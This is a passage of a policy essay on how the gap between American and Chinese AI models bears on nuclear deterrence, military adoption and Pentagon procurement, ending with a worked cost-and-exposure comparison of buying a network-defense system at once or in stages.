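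Others fear that a lead in AI could be decisive. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that by the mid-2030s a country far ahead in AI might be able to disarm a nuclear rival. The attacker would have to get around the rival's plans to launch on warning, destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and silo, shoot down missiles from any that survived, and overcome its own leaders' horror of nuclear war. Pimpale thinks cost has been the main obstacle. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the rival can add missiles for less than the attacker spends to stop them. If AI did most of the engineering and paperwork, Pimpale expects the cost of military hardware to fall about tenfold, but only for the country with the lead.

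His own figures suggest a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, research takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, overhead 21 to 22 percent, and production the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI made research and overhead free, total cost would fall by a factor of between

$$\frac{1}{0.51} \approx 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{0.31} \approx 3.2$$

For a tenfold cost reduction, production would also have to get about 70 to 80 percent cheaper. That is possible, since part of the price of components is engineering labor. Pimpale's example is a star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing, which can sell for over $100,000 with perhaps a few thousand dollars of parts. But his illustration of a winning defense uses a $100,000 interceptor, which requires a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut only brings the interceptor's cost down to the missile's. It would still leave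 the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for a space-based defense against one or two ICBMs at $16 billion to $54 billion.

Physical limits may also be an obstacle. Pimpale expects lasers on satellites to detect submarines down to 200 meters in clear weather, so a submarine could hide by going deeper or staying under cloud. Above all, the leader would have to stay ahead for the years it takes to build satellites and interceptors, and Chinese models have never trailed by more than 14 months. The best counterargument is that if AI speeds up research enough, a seven-month lead will matter far more than it does now. Nobody can rule that out, and recent forecasts of AI performance on written tests have been too low.

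Pimpale also warns that, whether or not the forecast is right, leaders who believe their deterrent is about to fail may build more missiles, plan to launch them sooner, or attack the other side's data centers. The Soviet search for signs of a first strike in the early 1980s shows that leaders can come to believe this without much evidence.

A third group thinks a gap of months between rivals' AI models matters little, because armed forces need years to absorb a new technology. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, made this case in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), which ranks institutions that can put AI to use alongside data, computing power and talent. In May 1940, for example, France and Britain together had more tanks than Germany, but Germany defeated France in six weeks.

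The Cipher Brief makes the same argument for 2026. Most military AI needs a network connection, which an enemy will try to cut. OpenAI's Pentagon contract covers only models that users reach through the cloud, so troops can't build them into weapons. In March, the Army announced a program for AI that works without good communications, but it is still at an early stage. Aaron Estes, a former defense official, told the site that most programs get stuck between the prototype and trusted use.

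The adoption view is hard to apply because adoption is what outsiders can measure least. The Cipher Brief cites a ranking that puts the United States 24th for AI use, far behind Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but the ranking covers civilians, and no one thinks Singapore has the stronger military. Adoption also matters less for uses that need little organizational change. A model that finds software flaws can help an attacker as soon as he has it, so a lag of a few months in AI models may matter a lot for hacking but hardly at all for tanks.

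### Where the Cold War comparison breaks down

In the lead-time model of the missile build-up, planners who want $k$ weapons for every rival weapon order $k(E - S)$ too many if they estimate that the rival has $E$ weapons when the true number is $S$. Several features of AI change this calculation.

The Pentagon ordered every Minuteman missile, but private companies build AI data centers for their own customers. Colossus 2, which cost an estimated $35.8 billion, serves Anthropic and the software company Cursor as well as its owner. Overestimating China would hardly change how many such sites exist, so $k$ is close to zero for computing power. For the military systems that run on that computing power, $k$ is larger.

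Software contracts are also easier to end than missile silos are to abandon, so approved AI systems are less likely to stay in the plan the way approved missiles did. The Pentagon signed a $200 million agreement with Anthropic in July 2025. Within a year they had fallen out because Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. But companies that sell AI benefit when officials fear a rival's AI, just as Convair benefited from fear of Soviet missiles when it argued for a high count of them.

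**Short lead times.** Planners can wait for evidence if they can respond quickly once they have it. Call the time they need to notice a new threat $d$, their own lead time $L_{\text{own}}$ and the rival's $L_{\text{rival}}$, counted from the first step that outsiders could detect. They will be exposed for

$$d + L_{\text{own}} - L_{\text{rival}}$$

months. For Minuteman in 1961, with prompt detection, that came to two to eight months. Suppose a Chinese lab improves a model in two months on machines it already has, and American evaluators take one month to notice. If the American answer is a software update that takes three months, the exposure is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 months. If it needs new equipment that takes 24 months, the exposure is 23. Fast software therefore helps whichever side has already fielded the hardware, and it makes waiting more dangerous for the side that hasn't.

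**Copying.** Buying more Minutemen did not give the Soviet Union any. But Chinese labs have trained models on American models' answers, and companies in several countries publish models that anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of these open models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. If the copying lag is $\tau$, then roughly

$$S(t) = A(t - \tau)$$

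where $A$ is the American level and $S$ the rival's. A faster American program then raises the rival's level too, $\tau$ months later. An official who sees the rival catching up and orders another sprint may be reacting to his own side's progress. Blocking the copying would lengthen $\tau$, and November's restrictions are a test of whether Washington can.

Open models also make estimating easier. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on chips it controlled and measured the model's capabilities. American analysts never test-fired a Soviet ICBM, and they learned the MiG-25's true capabilities only when a pilot defected with one.

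Cummings's worry about faked capabilities applies least to models that outsiders can download and most to systems that appear only in parades and videos. Selective reporting can mislead without any fakery, as the gap between DeepSeek's two months and CAISI's eight shows. A rival can also hide progress. In September 1961, satellite photographs ended most of the argument about Soviet missiles within weeks. Photographs can't settle arguments about software in a command post, so an overestimate or underestimate of Chinese military AI could last much longer than four years.

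### A purchase with a range and a dissent

Suppose that in May 2026 the Pentagon worries that China may have hacking tools as strong as any that the best American model, GPT-5.5, could support. It is considering a new system to protect 1,000 military networks.

The estimate of when a Chinese model will reach GPT-5.5's level uses real figures. If the lag holds, it will take eight months based on CAISI's figure, with a range of 4 to 14 months based on Epoch AI's record of past lags. DeepSeek's own results imply two months, which can serve as the dissenting estimate. The remaining figures rest on an invented assumption that Chinese hackers need six months to turn a model into a working tool. The tool would then arrive in month 14, with a range of 10 to 20, or in month 8 if the dissent is right.

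If the Pentagon buys at once, it pays $1 billion and has the system on every network by month 8. It then spends a month testing the system against GPT-5.5. If the design fails, it buys a different one for another $1 billion, ready in month 17.

If the Pentagon buys in stages, it first pays $200 million to equip 100 networks and prepare suppliers over three months, then tests the design in the fourth. If the design works, the Pentagon pays $900 million to equip the remaining networks, which are ready in month 9. If the design fails, the Pentagon repeats the first stage with another design and finishes in month 13.

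The second design works in both plans. The table shows how many months the Chinese tool exists while the networks lack a working defense.

| Tool arrives | At once, design works | At once, design fails | Staged, design works | Staged, design fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 8 (dissent) | 0 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Month 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Month 14 (main estimate) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Month 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

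Let $w$ be the chance that the first design fails. In billions of dollars, buying at once costs $1 + w$ on average and buying in stages costs $1.1 + 0.2w$, so the staged plan is cheaper when

$$1.1 + 0.2w < 1 + w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > \tfrac{1}{8}$$

If the chance of failure is one in three, buying at once costs an average of $1.33 billion and buying in stages costs $1.17 billion. Buying in stages also leaves the networks exposed for less time. If the main estimate is right, the average exposure is one month when buying at once and none when buying in stages. If the dissent is right, the averages are 3 months when buying at once and 2.3 months when buying in stages.

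Officials therefore don't have to decide who is right about the lag. Even if they fully accept the dissent, buying at once protects better only if the design is more than 80 percent likely to work, because it is one month faster if the design works and four months slower if it fails. If China secretly has such a model already, the tool arrives in month 6 and every plan is late, but the 80 percent threshold still applies. The most important uncertainty here is whether the Pentagon's own system will work, and the Pentagon can test that for $200 million.

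The answer would change if a small first stage could not reveal a failure. Tests with GPT-5.5 might miss one, because although it is a good stand-in for a Chinese model of equal strength, Chinese hackers may use theirs in ways the testers didn't think of. The answer would also change if the first stage took a year, as it might for a system that needs new radars or vehicles. Even if the design worked, the staged plan would then be ready in month 18, four months after the date in the main estimate.

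The pause in month 4 lets officials reassess China once more. By then CAISI could have tested newer Chinese models, and if their lag had grown to a year, the Pentagon could put off the $900 million or spend it on a better design. The Pentagon would probably have learned little about whether Chinese commanders meant to attack those networks.
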